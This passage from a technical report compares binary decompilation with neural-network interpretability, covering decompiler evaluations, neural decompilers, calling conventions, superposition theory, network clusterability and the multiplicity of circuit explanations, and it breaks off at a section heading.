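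The distance figures don't show any benefit from undoing optimizations. Phoenix, an older method that matches shapes and falls back on gotos, had the same mean distance as SAILR but three times the gotos. In a separate test on 953 Coreutils functions, adding the missing shapes to Phoenix reduced its gotos from 1,761 to 1,410, and adding the reversal of optimizations reduced them to 666, while the total distance changed by less than 1%. This may be partly because the distance measure is an approximation. On one large graph it gave 306 when the exact distance was 4.

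SAILR's rules came from studying one version of GCC, but they also worked on others. The next table covers 433 Coreutils functions, whose source code contains 20 gotos in total.

| Compiler | SAILR gotos | Hex-Rays gotos |
|---|---|---|
| GCC 5 | 152 | 464 |
| GCC 9 | 169 | 447 |
| GCC 11 | 170 | 451 |
| Clang 14 | 167 | 454 |

Clang is a separate compiler, but it implements similar optimizations. Microsoft's compiler differs more, and SAILR's advantage over Hex-Rays nearly vanished on code compiled with it. On 45 functions from the compression library Zlib, SAILR produced 12 gotos and Hex-Rays 14, but SAILR's output was 4% farther from the source than Hex-Rays' output.

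So the evidence favors methods that use knowledge of how the code was produced over methods that only aim for tidy output. But that knowledge has to fit the compiler, and the comparisons judge output by its closeness to the source, which favors methods designed to recover the source. Basque and colleagues defend that standard with data from people who decompiled a small program by hand. As their attempts came closer to the original bytes, they also came closer to the source. But these people were trying to reproduce the original program, so the data provide little evidence about which output is easiest to understand.

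### What analysts gain

Yakdan and colleagues tested readers in a 2016 user study of malware analysis. Their decompiler, DREAM++, extends DREAM with simpler expressions and more helpful names. It can name a variable after its role in a known library call, such as the source or destination of a copy. In *dewolf*, Enders, Behner and colleagues (2022) gave the study's results as one reason for building their own decompiler on the same algorithms.

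Enders and colleagues then ran three online surveys, with 135 complete responses in all. Many respondents were students who had taken a course in malware or program analysis, and some were professional reverse engineers. In the first survey, they randomly assigned each person the output of Ghidra, Hex-Rays or their own reimplementation of DREAM++ for a short recursive function, and asked what the function would return for certain inputs. They found no serious differences in comprehension, but with 37 complete responses across three groups, they could have detected only a large one. Respondents had no clear shared preference about gotos. They complained more about details such as how the decompiler displayed constants, and about compiler idioms, the odd instruction sequences that compilers substitute for simple operations like division.

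The second survey tested whether people could understand dewolf's output for an imitation of malware that generates random domain names. More than 60% identified the program's purpose, and slightly over 70% answered at least half the questions correctly. Nobody answered the same questions from another decompiler's output, so these figures don't show an advantage for dewolf.

In the third survey, all participants saw the output of dewolf, Hex-Rays and Ghidra for one function, without the tools' names. More than four in five ranked dewolf's output first, and 44 people praised its switch statement. The compiled code had no jump table, the usual sign of a switch, and the other two decompilers had produced nested ifs. Enders and colleagues conclude that decompilers should depart more boldly from the machine code's structure when this helps the reader. That is compatible with SAILR's approach,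 because the function's source did contain a switch, so departing from the machine code brought the output closer to what the programmer wrote. But in other questions, a majority sometimes preferred versions that matched neither the source nor the machine code, such as one with a section moved into an invented function.

These surveys mostly measure preference, and Enders and colleagues wrote the function in the third survey to contain many difficult constructs. No study here showed readers SAILR's and DREAM's output side by side, which would most directly test whether fidelity to the source helps readers more than tidiness does.

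The taxonomy of defects also bears on whether a reader can trust the output. Its 52 categories cover both code that is hard to read and code that behaves differently from the original. In 25 functions, Dramko and colleagues counted 2 expressions from Ghidra that were not equivalent to the source, 9 from Hex-Rays, 28 from RetDec and 52 from angr. They prefer to repair defects with fixed rules where possible, because analysts can learn how a rule fails. A reverse engineer in an earlier interview study made the same point about Hex-Rays, saying that it "is only wrong in specific ways".

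They also decompiled 25 Java functions and found almost nothing to classify, apart from some type conversions and a few subtle errors that they attribute to bugs in the decompiler. Java compiles to bytecode, which stores more information about the program than machine code does. The sample is small, but it supports the idea that the information the compiler keeps matters more than the sophistication of the decompiler.

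### How analysts work in practice

Analysts rarely need a whole program in readable form. *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* records a conversation between the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and Itay Yona, an expert reverse engineer. Binaries can be hundreds of megabytes, and Yona tries to translate as few instructions as possible. He runs the program on various inputs, guesses how a programmer would have written it, and looks for evidence to distinguish between his guesses. In his experience, experts examine details only after finding the part that matters, while beginners follow every detail from the bottom up.

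Much of the evidence comes from motifs, patterns that occur in few other contexts. If a program's image-reading code calls a large block full of floating-point multiplications, that block is very likely decompressing the image, because such multiplications are rare elsewhere. Analysts can also start from the program's calls to the operating system. To find where Photoshop checks its serial number, an analyst can enter a wrong one and pause the program at every call that opens a message box. The analyst can then trace the list of functions waiting to finish back to the check.

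This is one expert's account, but it agrees with the interview study of 16 professionals that Dramko and colleagues summarize, in which analysts moved from an overview to scanning parts of the program and then to focused experiments. The account also implies that measures of how faithfully a tool reproduces every function miss part of how conventions help an analyst. Motifs are useful because most code doesn't contain them, and guesses about the programmer help because programmers solve familiar problems in familiar ways.

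Nanda was surprised because he had expected full decompilation to be the goal. He also noted a major difference between software and neural networks. Software usually represents its inputs in standard ways, such as an image with a height and a width, whereas finding a network's representations is hard in itself.

### Optimized and obfuscated code

Compiling the same source at different optimization levels shows what happens when machine code corresponds less closely to its source. Basque and colleagues did this for 5,752 functions from the Debian packages, whose source contains 1,000 gotos.

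| | O0 | O1 | O2 | O3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays gotos | 652 | 2,654 | 3,718 | 3,924 |
| Ghidra gotos | 1,453 | 3,311 | 4,209 | 4,324 |
| SAILR gotos | 426 | 1,148 | 1,542 | 1,596 |
| Hex-Rays mean distance | 15.07 | 18.10 | 18.95 | 19.88 |
| SAILR mean distance | 16.03 | 18.39 | 19.19 | 20.08 |
| DREAM mean distance | 24.05 | 30.66 | 38.84 | 40.71 |

From O0 to O2, the number of gotos in Hex-Rays' output grew almost sixfold, and the output's mean distance from the source grew by about a quarter. Most of the increase came with the first level of optimization. DREAM's mean distance rose by over 60%. SAILR's goto count stayed closest to the source's at every level except O0, where it kept at most 426 of the programmers' 1,000 gotos. Its rules for reversing optimizations evidently remove some real gotos when there is little optimization to reverse. These figures probably understate the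 effect of optimization on real software, because Basque and colleagues switched off inlining in their main evaluation to keep functions comparable.

Ordinary optimization breaks up the structure of ifs and loops but keeps the calling convention wherever separately compiled code has to work together. Obfuscation deliberately targets whatever the analyst relies on. An obfuscator may insert junk instructions, encrypt parts of the code, or add opaque predicates, which are tests that always give the same result but look as if they could vary. Some remedies restore conventions. For example, Abusabha and Hwang describe a system by Saidi and colleagues that normalizes stack use, reassembles scattered function bodies and rewrites calling conventions.

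Obfuscated binaries have been measured less. Dramko and colleagues had none in their sample and warn that such programs may have defects their taxonomy lacks. For these cases, Yona advises remembering that the processor must eventually run the real instructions, so encrypted code has to be decrypted at some point. Code must therefore still follow the processor's rules even if obfuscation removes the patterns left by compilers and programmers.

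### Neural decompilers

Neural decompilers are language models trained on pairs of source code and compiled or decompiled code. They can supply names and idioms that no rule could recover, because they have learned what programs usually look like, but they can also produce fluent code that behaves differently from the original program.

*Idioms* (2025) addresses type recovery. Earlier neural decompilers often used a record in their output without defining it, and benchmarks didn't expose this weakness. Only 1.9% of functions in the real-code test set of ExeBench, a standard collection of C functions, use a type that the programmer defined, compared with 53.4% in the dataset built for *Idioms*. The Idioms models write a function and its type definitions together, so that field names agree. They can also take in the decompiled code of the target function's callers and callees, which supplied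 missing evidence about record layouts and improved their recovery by up to 63%.

Decaf, a 2026 system by Shypula and colleagues, tries to make decompiled code correct. A 22-billion-parameter model writes 32 versions of Ghidra's output, and Decaf compiles each one. If a version compiles to the original bytes, apart from addresses that the linker fills in later, Decaf selects it. Otherwise, a second model picks the version whose machine code looks most likely to behave like the original. The table gives the share of stripped ExeBench functions whose decompiled version passed all tests. Text distance is the number of character edits needed to turn the decompiled version into the source, as a percentage of the longer text's length.

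| | Correct at O0 | Correct at O2 | Text distance at O2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra with added declarations | 83.1% | 80.3% | 70.7% |
| LLM4Decompile, an earlier neural decompiler | 30.2% | 24.0% | 61.2% |
| Idioms | 42.8% | 26.0% | 62.2% |
| Decaf, one attempt | 68.1% | 59.1% | 59.2% |
| Decaf, best of 32 | 87.3% | 83.9% | 55.5% |

Optimization lowered Ghidra's score by about 3 percentage points and the neural decompilers' scores by 6 to 17 points when they had a single attempt. With a search among 32 attempts, Decaf's drop was also about 3 points. Decaf scores far higher than the other neural systems, but it is correct only slightly more often than Ghidra once Ghidra's output includes the declarations needed to compile it. Decaf's main advantage over Ghidra is that its code reads more like the source, though it requires running two large models.

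The tests can miss errors, and an analyst with an unknown binary won't have them. Comparing bytes is more useful in practice because the analyst would know which functions matched exactly. At O2, 70.9% of functions had a version that did. But the comparison requires knowing the compiler and its settings, or searching for them, so even the neural approach depends on compilers behaving regularly. ExeBench functions are also short, about 14 lines on average, and rarely involve the complex types that make real programs hard.

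### Three useful properties

These results suggest that a regularity in compiled code helps analysts when it has three properties. This is the report's own inference, and no study cited here tested it as a whole.

A regularity is useful for analysis when it holds nearly everywhere. A rule about preserving registers can reject false code only because real code almost never breaks it. SAILR assumes that a goto between similar pieces of code is a trace of optimization. That assumption is less reliable, and at O0 it leads SAILR to remove gotos that were in the source.

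The analyst also knows the compiler's design choices beforehand. Basque and colleagues wrote rules after reading GCC's source code and intermediate files, then applied them to programs they had never seen. The same rules worked on code from Clang, whose designers had made similar choices, but helped little on code from Microsoft's compiler.

Finally, an analyst can check them locally. The stack test needs only one function, a search for duplicated statements needs only one region of a graph, and Decaf can recompile a single function and compare its bytes. Record types lack this property. Compilers lay records out by fixed, published rules, but the evidence for any one record is spread over many functions, and types remain among the hardest things to recover.

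## Theory: why compilers keep conventions and what training has instead

A compiler usually translates one source file at a time. A function in that file may have callers in other files, in libraries, or in programs not yet written. The compiler can't adjust those callers, so both sides follow a published set of rules, the application binary interface (ABI). If separate compilation is the reason for conventions, compilers should be free to drop them for functions whose callers are all known.

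### Where compilers may drop the convention

The standard for 64-bit x86 systems makes this exception in its chapter *Function Calling Sequence*, which requires only global functions, those that other files can reach, to follow the calling convention. Local functions may use something else, although the standard recommends the usual convention where possible. In *Which spec has defined the calling sequence of static C functions*, the Red Hat engineer Haley (2018) wrote on a GCC mailing list: "We can do anything we want inside a translation unit" (one source file with the files it includes), provided that everything reachable from outside has a standard interface. Link-time optimization widens this freedom by postponing part of the compiler's work until it has the whole program's code.

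LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, uses this freedom. In its test file *fastcc.ll*, the optimizer switches local functions to a convention called fastcc, except for a function whose programmer asked for a particular convention. A note by the developer Hal Finkel in *LLVM backend for 6502* explains the gain on 64-bit PowerPC processors. The standard convention sets aside an ordinary register and stack space for every argument, even a floating-point number passed in a separate floating-point register, because a call may be compiled without access to the function's declared parameters. With fastcc, the compiler doesn't reserve this space when it would go unused.

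LLVM makes the switch only if the program never takes the function's address. A program that stores the address can call the function later through a pointer, and the compiler then can't determine which function the call will reach. This is a second reason for conventions, and it applies even when one compiler sees all the code.

The programming language Go illustrates both reasons. Its old convention passed arguments on the stack, and experiments suggested that passing them in registers would make programs about 5% faster. But Clements (2019), in *Proposal*, reports that existing assembly code had blocked almost every substantial change to the convention. Public repositories held roughly 170,000 lines of this assembly code, often in important cryptographic and numerical packages. Programmers had written it by hand for the old convention, and the Go compiler couldn't rewrite it. Clements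 therefore proposed a stable convention for assembly and an internal one that could change with every release, with small wrappers to translate between them.

According to Go's internal ABI specification, all functions written in Go follow the internal convention, so Go kept a single convention for its own functions even after they no longer had to follow the one used by assembly code. Clements had considered giving each function its own convention, but indirect calls would then have worked only if each function's type included its convention.

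Compilers also seem to keep conventions where they don't have to. DASSA's rule about preserving registers almost never rejected real code, although ordinary programs contain many local functions. Compilers probably do this because generating all code the same way is simpler.

Compiled code can follow a convention and still contain little evidence for an analyst to use. In *When Function Signature Recovery Meets Compiler Optimization*, Lin and Gao studied 1,344 C and C++ applications and examined tools such as TypeArmor, which counts a function's arguments by checking which argument registers the caller fills and the function reads. TypeArmor's published accuracy was 83% for functions and 79% for calls, but it fell to 73% and 72% on the same programs built with newer compilers.

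In one of Lin and Gao's examples, a function receives six arguments and immediately passes the first four to another function. These are already in the right registers, so the compiler emits no instructions to put them there. TypeArmor relies on such instructions and therefore detects no arguments. Every argument is still where the calling convention puts it, although Lin and Gao describe such optimizations as possible violations of the convention. *DeCompCert* (2026), a verified decompiler for the output of one compiler, faces a similar problem. It starts from the calling convention, but a 64-bit value may be a number or a pointer, and an unused result leaves the return type undetermined. It therefore ranks the possible signatures and tries to validate them.

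### What this predicts for networks

Gradient descent adjusts all of a network's weights together, so each layer is trained alongside every later layer that uses its output. The network therefore resembles a single compilation unit, and the argument from separate compilation implies that nothing inside it needs a stable interface.

If one layer computes h = Ax and the next computes y = Bh, replacing A with MA and B with BM⁻¹ leaves y the same for any invertible matrix M. Rotating the residual stream, described earlier, is one example. A compiler with access to every caller could similarly swap two argument registers throughout a program, but it has only a few registers to rearrange, while there are infinitely many choices of M.

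The argument shows only that nothing requires trained networks to be regular. Training may still produce some regularity for other reasons, and developers can create conditions that favor it, as in simulated evolution experiments where the goal keeps changing.

The architecture also imposes rules. In a transformer, only attention heads can move information between tokens, and all layers must use the same basis for the residual stream. These rules have no exceptions, and an analyst knows them before looking at any weights. But they are more like a processor's instruction set than a calling convention, because they determine which operations are possible, not where the network keeps a particular piece of information.

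Elementwise activation functions remove much of the remaining freedom. Let the second layer compute y = B·ReLU(h), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and take h = (1, −1). ReLU gives (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). Rotating h first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The results differ, so M⁻¹ no longer undoes the rotation. The only changes of basis that give the same result before or after ReLU for every input are reordering the neurons and multiplying them by positive numbers.

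This is why a layer with an activation function has a privileged basis. But ReLU also makes it worthwhile for features to share dimensions.

### Why rarely active features share dimensions

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its five features in two dimensions, compresses n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

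Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. To reconstruct a feature, the model takes the dot product of h with that feature's column, adds a bias from b and applies ReLU. In the training data, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss is the sum of the features' squared errors, each weighted by the feature's importance.

The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one dimension. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and set b to zero to keep the arithmetic simple. The model can keep the first feature and drop the second, with W = [1, 0]. It then always outputs zero for the second feature. That feature's average squared value when active is 1/3, so the expected loss is p/3.

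Alternatively, the model can store the features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1]. The formula then gives x′₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x′₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only the first feature is active, with value 0.8, the model correctly recovers 0.8 and 0. If the features are 0.8 and 0.3, it recovers 0.5 and 0, so each is off by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. Errors occur only when both features are active, which has probability p². The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, and this error occurs for each of the two features, so the expected loss is p²/3.

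| Solution | Expected loss | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one feature, drop the other | p/3 | 0.167 | 0.0033 |
| Opposite directions, with ReLU | p²/3 | 0.083 | 0.000033 |
| Opposite directions, without ReLU | 2p/3 | 0.333 | 0.0067 |

For features that are active 1% of the time, sharing the dimension reduces the loss a hundredfold. Without ReLU, sharing would be worse than dropping a feature, because when only one feature is active, with a value of 0.8, the other output would be a false −0.8.

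If the second feature has r times the importance of the first, with r below 1, then by the same calculation, sharing is better when p is less than 2r/(1 + r). A feature with a tenth of the importance would be stored only if the features were active less than about 18% of the time. Elhage and colleagues found that trained models also switch abruptly between dropping a feature and storing it in superposition.

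In this example, the −1 entries in the matrix WᵀW connect each feature to the other's output. They are a very small instance of the interference weights that Olah and colleagues describe.

With three features and two dimensions, two features can share one dimension while the third has its own. The loss is again p²/3, compared with p/3 for dropping a feature. The three features can also point 120 degrees apart, so that x′₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2). When only one feature is active, the other two outputs are negative before the ReLU, which sets them to their correct value of zero.

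Features also formed regular shapes in larger models. In runs with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had. The results clustered at 1/2 (opposite pairs), 2/3 (triangles), 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/5 (pentagons) and 3/8 (square antiprisms, which have eight corners). So training can produce regularity that nobody designed. This regularity would be hard to rely on in a real network, because the shapes deform when features differ in importance or frequency, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that the geometry is partly specific to the toy model.

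### Computing in superposition

The toy model only stores features and reads them back. Storage takes few neurons because high-dimensional spaces have a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the number of neurons needed to represent features can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of features. A network also has to compute new features from old ones, which takes more neurons.

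Theorists usually study logical ANDs, such as "the text is Python code *and* the position is inside a string". One neuron can compute the AND of two features that are each 0 or 1, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Computing the AND of every pair among m features this way takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for a thousand features.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that far fewer neurons can suffice if only a few features are active at once. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and responds when at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both features of a pair then gives the AND of that pair, with a small error. For m features, the number of neurons grows as m^(2/3) times powers of log m, even when the input features are themselves in superposition.

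Those powers can be large. In the simpler case where every input has its own neuron, the proof uses a number of neurons proportional to (log m)⁸. For a thousand features, that is about five million neurons, ignoring constant factors, or ten times as many as the simple method needs. The theorem therefore describes how the number of neurons grows, but provides little information about networks of a particular size.

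Hänni and colleagues also proved that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, suitable weighted sums of the neurons approximate all the pairwise ANDs. So being able to read a combination of features from a layer is weak evidence that training put the combination there or that the network uses it.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) counted the possible lists of m′ ANDs to find a lower bound on the size of networks that compute a chosen list. For example, four inputs form six pairs, so there are 6 × 5 = 30 ordered lists of two different ANDs. Four bits distinguish only 16 cases, so a network design whose weights select among these lists needs at least five bits of weights. In general, the weights must hold on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A layer of n neurons has a square weight matrix with n² entries, so with a fixed number of layers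 and of bits per weight, n must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′).

The bound holds for any activation function, and a version of it holds for networks that make errors on some inputs. The smaller figure from Hänni and colleagues is consistent with the bound because their network always computes every pair, so it doesn't have to record which pairs to compute.

Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to the bound, using on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons. In the simplest version, each AND gets a random set of neurons, called its output channel. The first weight matrix sends both inputs of the AND to every neuron in the channel, and each neuron subtracts 1. After ReLU, the result is 1 if both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. Channels overlap, so other ANDs add some noise, but averaging over the channel shrinks it and a final threshold removes it. Inputs that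 occur in many ANDs would cause too much overlap, so the full construction treats them separately. Adler and Shavit report that later work found the output-channel technique in small networks trained by gradient descent.

### The price of one feature per neuron

Suppose a layer has to compute a million features, each an AND of two inputs. With one neuron per feature, it needs a million neurons. The lower bound gives √(1,000,000 × 20), or about 4,500, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. The construction gives 1,000 × 20, or 20,000. Both formulas omit constant factors, so the real numbers could differ considerably. Ignoring those factors, a layer with one neuron per feature is 50 times as wide as the construction and about 220 times as wide as the lower bound.

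The million-neuron layer has more neurons than the superposed network but fewer connections. Each of its neurons needs only two nonzero input weights, so there are two million in all. The superposed network has 20,000 neurons, and a full matrix between two layers of that width has 400 million weights. The wide layer doesn't need a longer description either. Naming one of a million inputs takes 20 bits, so listing the two inputs to every AND takes 40 million bits. Choosing among all possible lists of this kind requires about 39 million bits, so the plain list is almost as short as possible.

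Superposition therefore saves neurons but not necessarily connections or information. The rule takes a lot of memory and compute when the computer stores and multiplies every weight, including the zeros. A million-neuron layer with a million inputs then has a trillion weights, nearly all zero. If hardware could skip the zeros with no extra work, much of the theoretical overhead would disappear, but compute measurements show that current hardware is far from that.

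The estimate also depends on how many features are active at once. Adler and Shavit's main construction assumes a small fixed number. Their extension to v active inputs multiplies the required network size by a factor on the order of v·2^v·log m, where m is the number of inputs. For ten active inputs, v·2^v alone is 10,240, which would eliminate the saving in this example. This limit applies to one construction, and other networks might do better.

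Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a much milder dependence for one part of the problem in *The Ball and the Box*. They store m features as random directions in a d-dimensional vector, with k features active at a time. For each pair of features, a separate readout unit adds its readings of the two. Without noise the sum would be 0, 1 or 2, and the unit outputs an AND if the sum exceeds a threshold. The other active features add noise of about √(k/d) to each reading. They worked out, to a first approximation, how large d has to be for the unit outputs to be correct for all pairs. For a million features with 20 active, their formulas give these widths.

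| Requirement | Threshold at 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The expected number of errors approaches zero | 5,400 | 3,400 |
| All outputs are correct with probability approaching one | 4,700 | 3,200 |

The best threshold is above 1.5 because about 20 million pairs have exactly one active feature and could give a false positive, while only 190 have two and could give a false negative. Keeping the average number of errors low is a stricter requirement than making a perfect result likely, because one unlucky reading can cause errors in thousands of pairs at once. Such readings can be too rare to affect the probability of a perfect result and still raise the average.

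These widths are hundreds of times smaller than the width needed to give each feature its own dimension. But they include only the shared store, and each pair still has its own readout unit.

### Does training find such solutions?

Proofs that a compact solution exists don't show that gradient descent finds it. A standard toy example seemed to provide that evidence. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons that appeared to compute ReLU separately for 100 rarely active inputs. Its average loss per input was below 0.0833, the value for a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest.

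*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026) traced this advantage to an unintended effect of the architecture. The network carries its 100 inputs along random directions that are not quite perpendicular, so each input leaks slightly into the others. Training this network is equivalent to training a simpler one on the target ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes other inputs into each answer. Part of the task is therefore linear mixing, which 50 neurons can partly reproduce.

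With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the simple baseline on rarely active inputs. A network trained with M and then retrained without it also fell back to the baseline immediately. A network built from M alone beat the baseline but didn't match the trained network's loss, so the mechanism is still not fully explained. *Compressed Computation* (2025) warns that the narrow hidden layers of earlier toy models make it hard to tell computation in superposition from other kinds of compression.

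The finding removes one piece of evidence, but the theorems still hold. It also makes estimates of how much real networks would lose with one feature per neuron less certain. If training uses superposition less efficiently than the best constructions do, networks would lose less without it than the bounds suggest.

### Undecidable in general, workable in practice

Even if every feature had its own neuron, understanding a network could be hard in the worst case. That might not prevent useful analysis in practice. Analysts disassemble programs every day, although no method can disassemble every program perfectly.

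No algorithm can separate code from data in every program, because doing so would require solving Turing's halting problem. Suppose a program runs a loop and then jumps to some bytes that nothing else uses. Those bytes are code only if the loop ends, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether a loop ends. *On The Decidability Of Disassembling Binaries* (Engel, Verbeek and Ravindran, 2024) points out that the problem becomes easy under a different definition of disassembly, in which a tool decodes an instruction at every address without determining which ones will run. The result behaves like the original as long as the program doesn't modify its own code.

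They then proved five theorems about what a disassembler needs for different purposes, and checked the proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

| Purpose | What the binary must not do | Information the disassembler needs |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Modify its own code | None |
| Verifying safety | Modify its own code | A list that includes every reachable instruction |
| Following all paths | Modify its own code | The targets of computed jumps |
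| Changing instructions in place | Also: jump into the middle of an instruction, or read its code as data | None |
| Decompiling or moving code | Also: depend on where it sits in memory | The targets of computed jumps |

Most ordinary binaries satisfy many of these conditions, and the missing information is often easy to approximate. The general result covers all possible programs, including ones written to defeat analysis.

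A single pass through a network always ends, so the halting problem doesn't arise. If the set of possible inputs is finite, an analyst could in principle try them all, but there are usually far too many. Some questions about networks are still hard to answer. Neurons can compute AND, OR and NOT, so a network can represent any logical formula. Deciding whether any input of zeros and ones activates a certain neuron is therefore at least as hard as the Boolean satisfiability problem, which has no known efficient solution in general.

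Like the result about disassembly, this concerns the worst case, so ordinary trained networks may still be analyzable. Disassemblers work because compilers produce a narrow and regular class of programs. Nobody has shown that gradient descent produces a comparably easy class of networks, so the success of disassembly is no reason to expect similar success with them.

Engel and colleagues also note that some of the conditions can hold by construction. If no region of memory is both writable and executable, a program can't modify its own code, and the analyst doesn't have to prove it doesn't. Restricting a network's architecture or weights can give the same kind of guarantee. For example, a connection whose weight is exactly zero has no effect, whatever the input.

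## Observations of networks trained in the ordinary way

Researchers can test every possible circuit in a small network, or translate the whole network into a program, to check whether ordinary training produced regular structure. For large models, they rely on tools that recover only parts of the computation.

### Clusters of neurons

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues measured modularity by treating a network as a graph and dividing its neurons into clusters. Each neuron is a node, and the strength of the link between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight connecting them.

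They score a division into k clusters X₁, ..., Xₖ by its normalized cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the link strengths at every neuron in the cluster, and W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave it. If vol(Xᵢ) is 10 and W(Xᵢ, rest) is 3, the cluster adds 0.3 to the n-cut. The n-cut is 0 when the clusters are completely separate and can't exceed k.

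No efficient method is known for finding the division with the lowest n-cut, so Filan and colleagues approximate it with spectral clustering. Let A be the matrix of link strengths and D the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total link strength. The algorithm computes the k eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every neuron, and strongly linked neurons tend to get similar numbers. The algorithm then groups neurons that have similar lists of k numbers.

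A few large weights can lower the n-cut by themselves. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the network again. The table gives results from the first version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). Its networks classified small images and had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, with 90% of the weights pruned to zero by the end of training. Half were trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Each row covers ten networks, each divided into four clusters and shuffled 320 times.

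| Dataset | Dropout | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

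Dividing an n-cut by four gives the average share of a cluster's link strength that goes outside the cluster. The lowest share in the table is 43%, for Fashion-MNIST with dropout. Shuffling raises it to 50%, and networks with random initial weights have shares of 58% to 61%. The difference between trained and shuffled networks is reliable but small, and the 2020 paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

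The clusters seem to depend on learning something, but not on the task having natural parts. Networks trained on more randomly labeled random images than they could memorize were no more clusterable than their shuffles. When the set was small enough, all ten networks trained without dropout memorized it and had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, although the difference in n-cuts appeared only after pruning.

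In the 2021 paper, Filan and colleagues also trained networks on a task that divides naturally into parts. The networks saw two digits side by side and had to give the last digit of their sum. Compared with networks that saw two examples of the same digit and had to name it, these networks were more clusterable relative to their shuffles but not in absolute terms. Six large image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffles.

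Ordinary training produces some modularity, and a suitable training loss can raise it, but the resulting clusters don't help an analyst the way functions in a binary do. Nearly half of a typical cluster's link strength crosses its boundary, and there is no known convention for what the signals crossing it mean. The clustering method also uses only the weights, so it doesn't show whether a cluster does anything a person could name.

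### Many circuits for one behavior

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests for circuits lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to test every circuit in it.

They deleted everything outside each candidate circuit and ran the circuit as its own network. Eighty-five circuits still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed every way to read its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activations. The circuits had 536 such readings on average, and 45,543 in total.

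These readings can differ in their intermediate results. For example, one can compute XOR as "(a or b) and not (a and b)" or as "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". If both inputs are 1, "a or b" and "a and b" in the first formula are both 1, while "a and not b" and "b and not a" in the second are both 0.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that might hold their intermediate results. They tested candidate neurons with interchange interventions, in which they replaced the neurons' activations on one input with those from another and made the same swap in the algorithm. A match was perfect if the network and the algorithm gave the same output after every swap. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 ways, not counting matches contained in larger ones.

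The number of explanations increased with network size. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts partly reflect how the researchers define a circuit. Adding an unnecessary connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit, so many of the 85 may differ only trivially. The deletion test is also weak, because it shows only that a circuit can do the task alone, and the full network may not rely on that circuit. However, choosing the smallest circuit didn't resolve the ambiguity, and the interchange test is much stricter than the deletion test.

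Spare capacity may be part of the reason a network can have multiple explanations. Training networks to compute more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A language model has far more to compute, but nobody has shown that this makes its circuits unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that multiple explanations may be acceptable if the goal is only to predict or control the network.

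Decompilation has no unique answer either, but the versions of createDimensions discussed earlier all divide, compare and multiply the same quantities, because the instructions fix those steps. The tests on the XOR network don't determine which neurons carry out the computation or which intermediate results they produce, so an analyst can't expect such tests alone to recover a unique program.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid the problem by testing only whether two networks use the same algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering parts that its behavior doesn't depend on. If the two networks share an algorithm, the similarity of the variants' internal representations should not show which network each variant came from. Their score is near 1 when the variants can't be matched to their networks this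 way and near 0 when they can.

In one test, hand-built transformers that sorted a list and ones that counted its elements scored 0.01 against each other. On a sentence-completion task, two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, scored 0.13 against each other, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the families. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits for the task. But Sun and Toneva had to know which components lay outside the circuit to make the variants, so the method still depends on circuit discovery.

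### Decompiling small transformers

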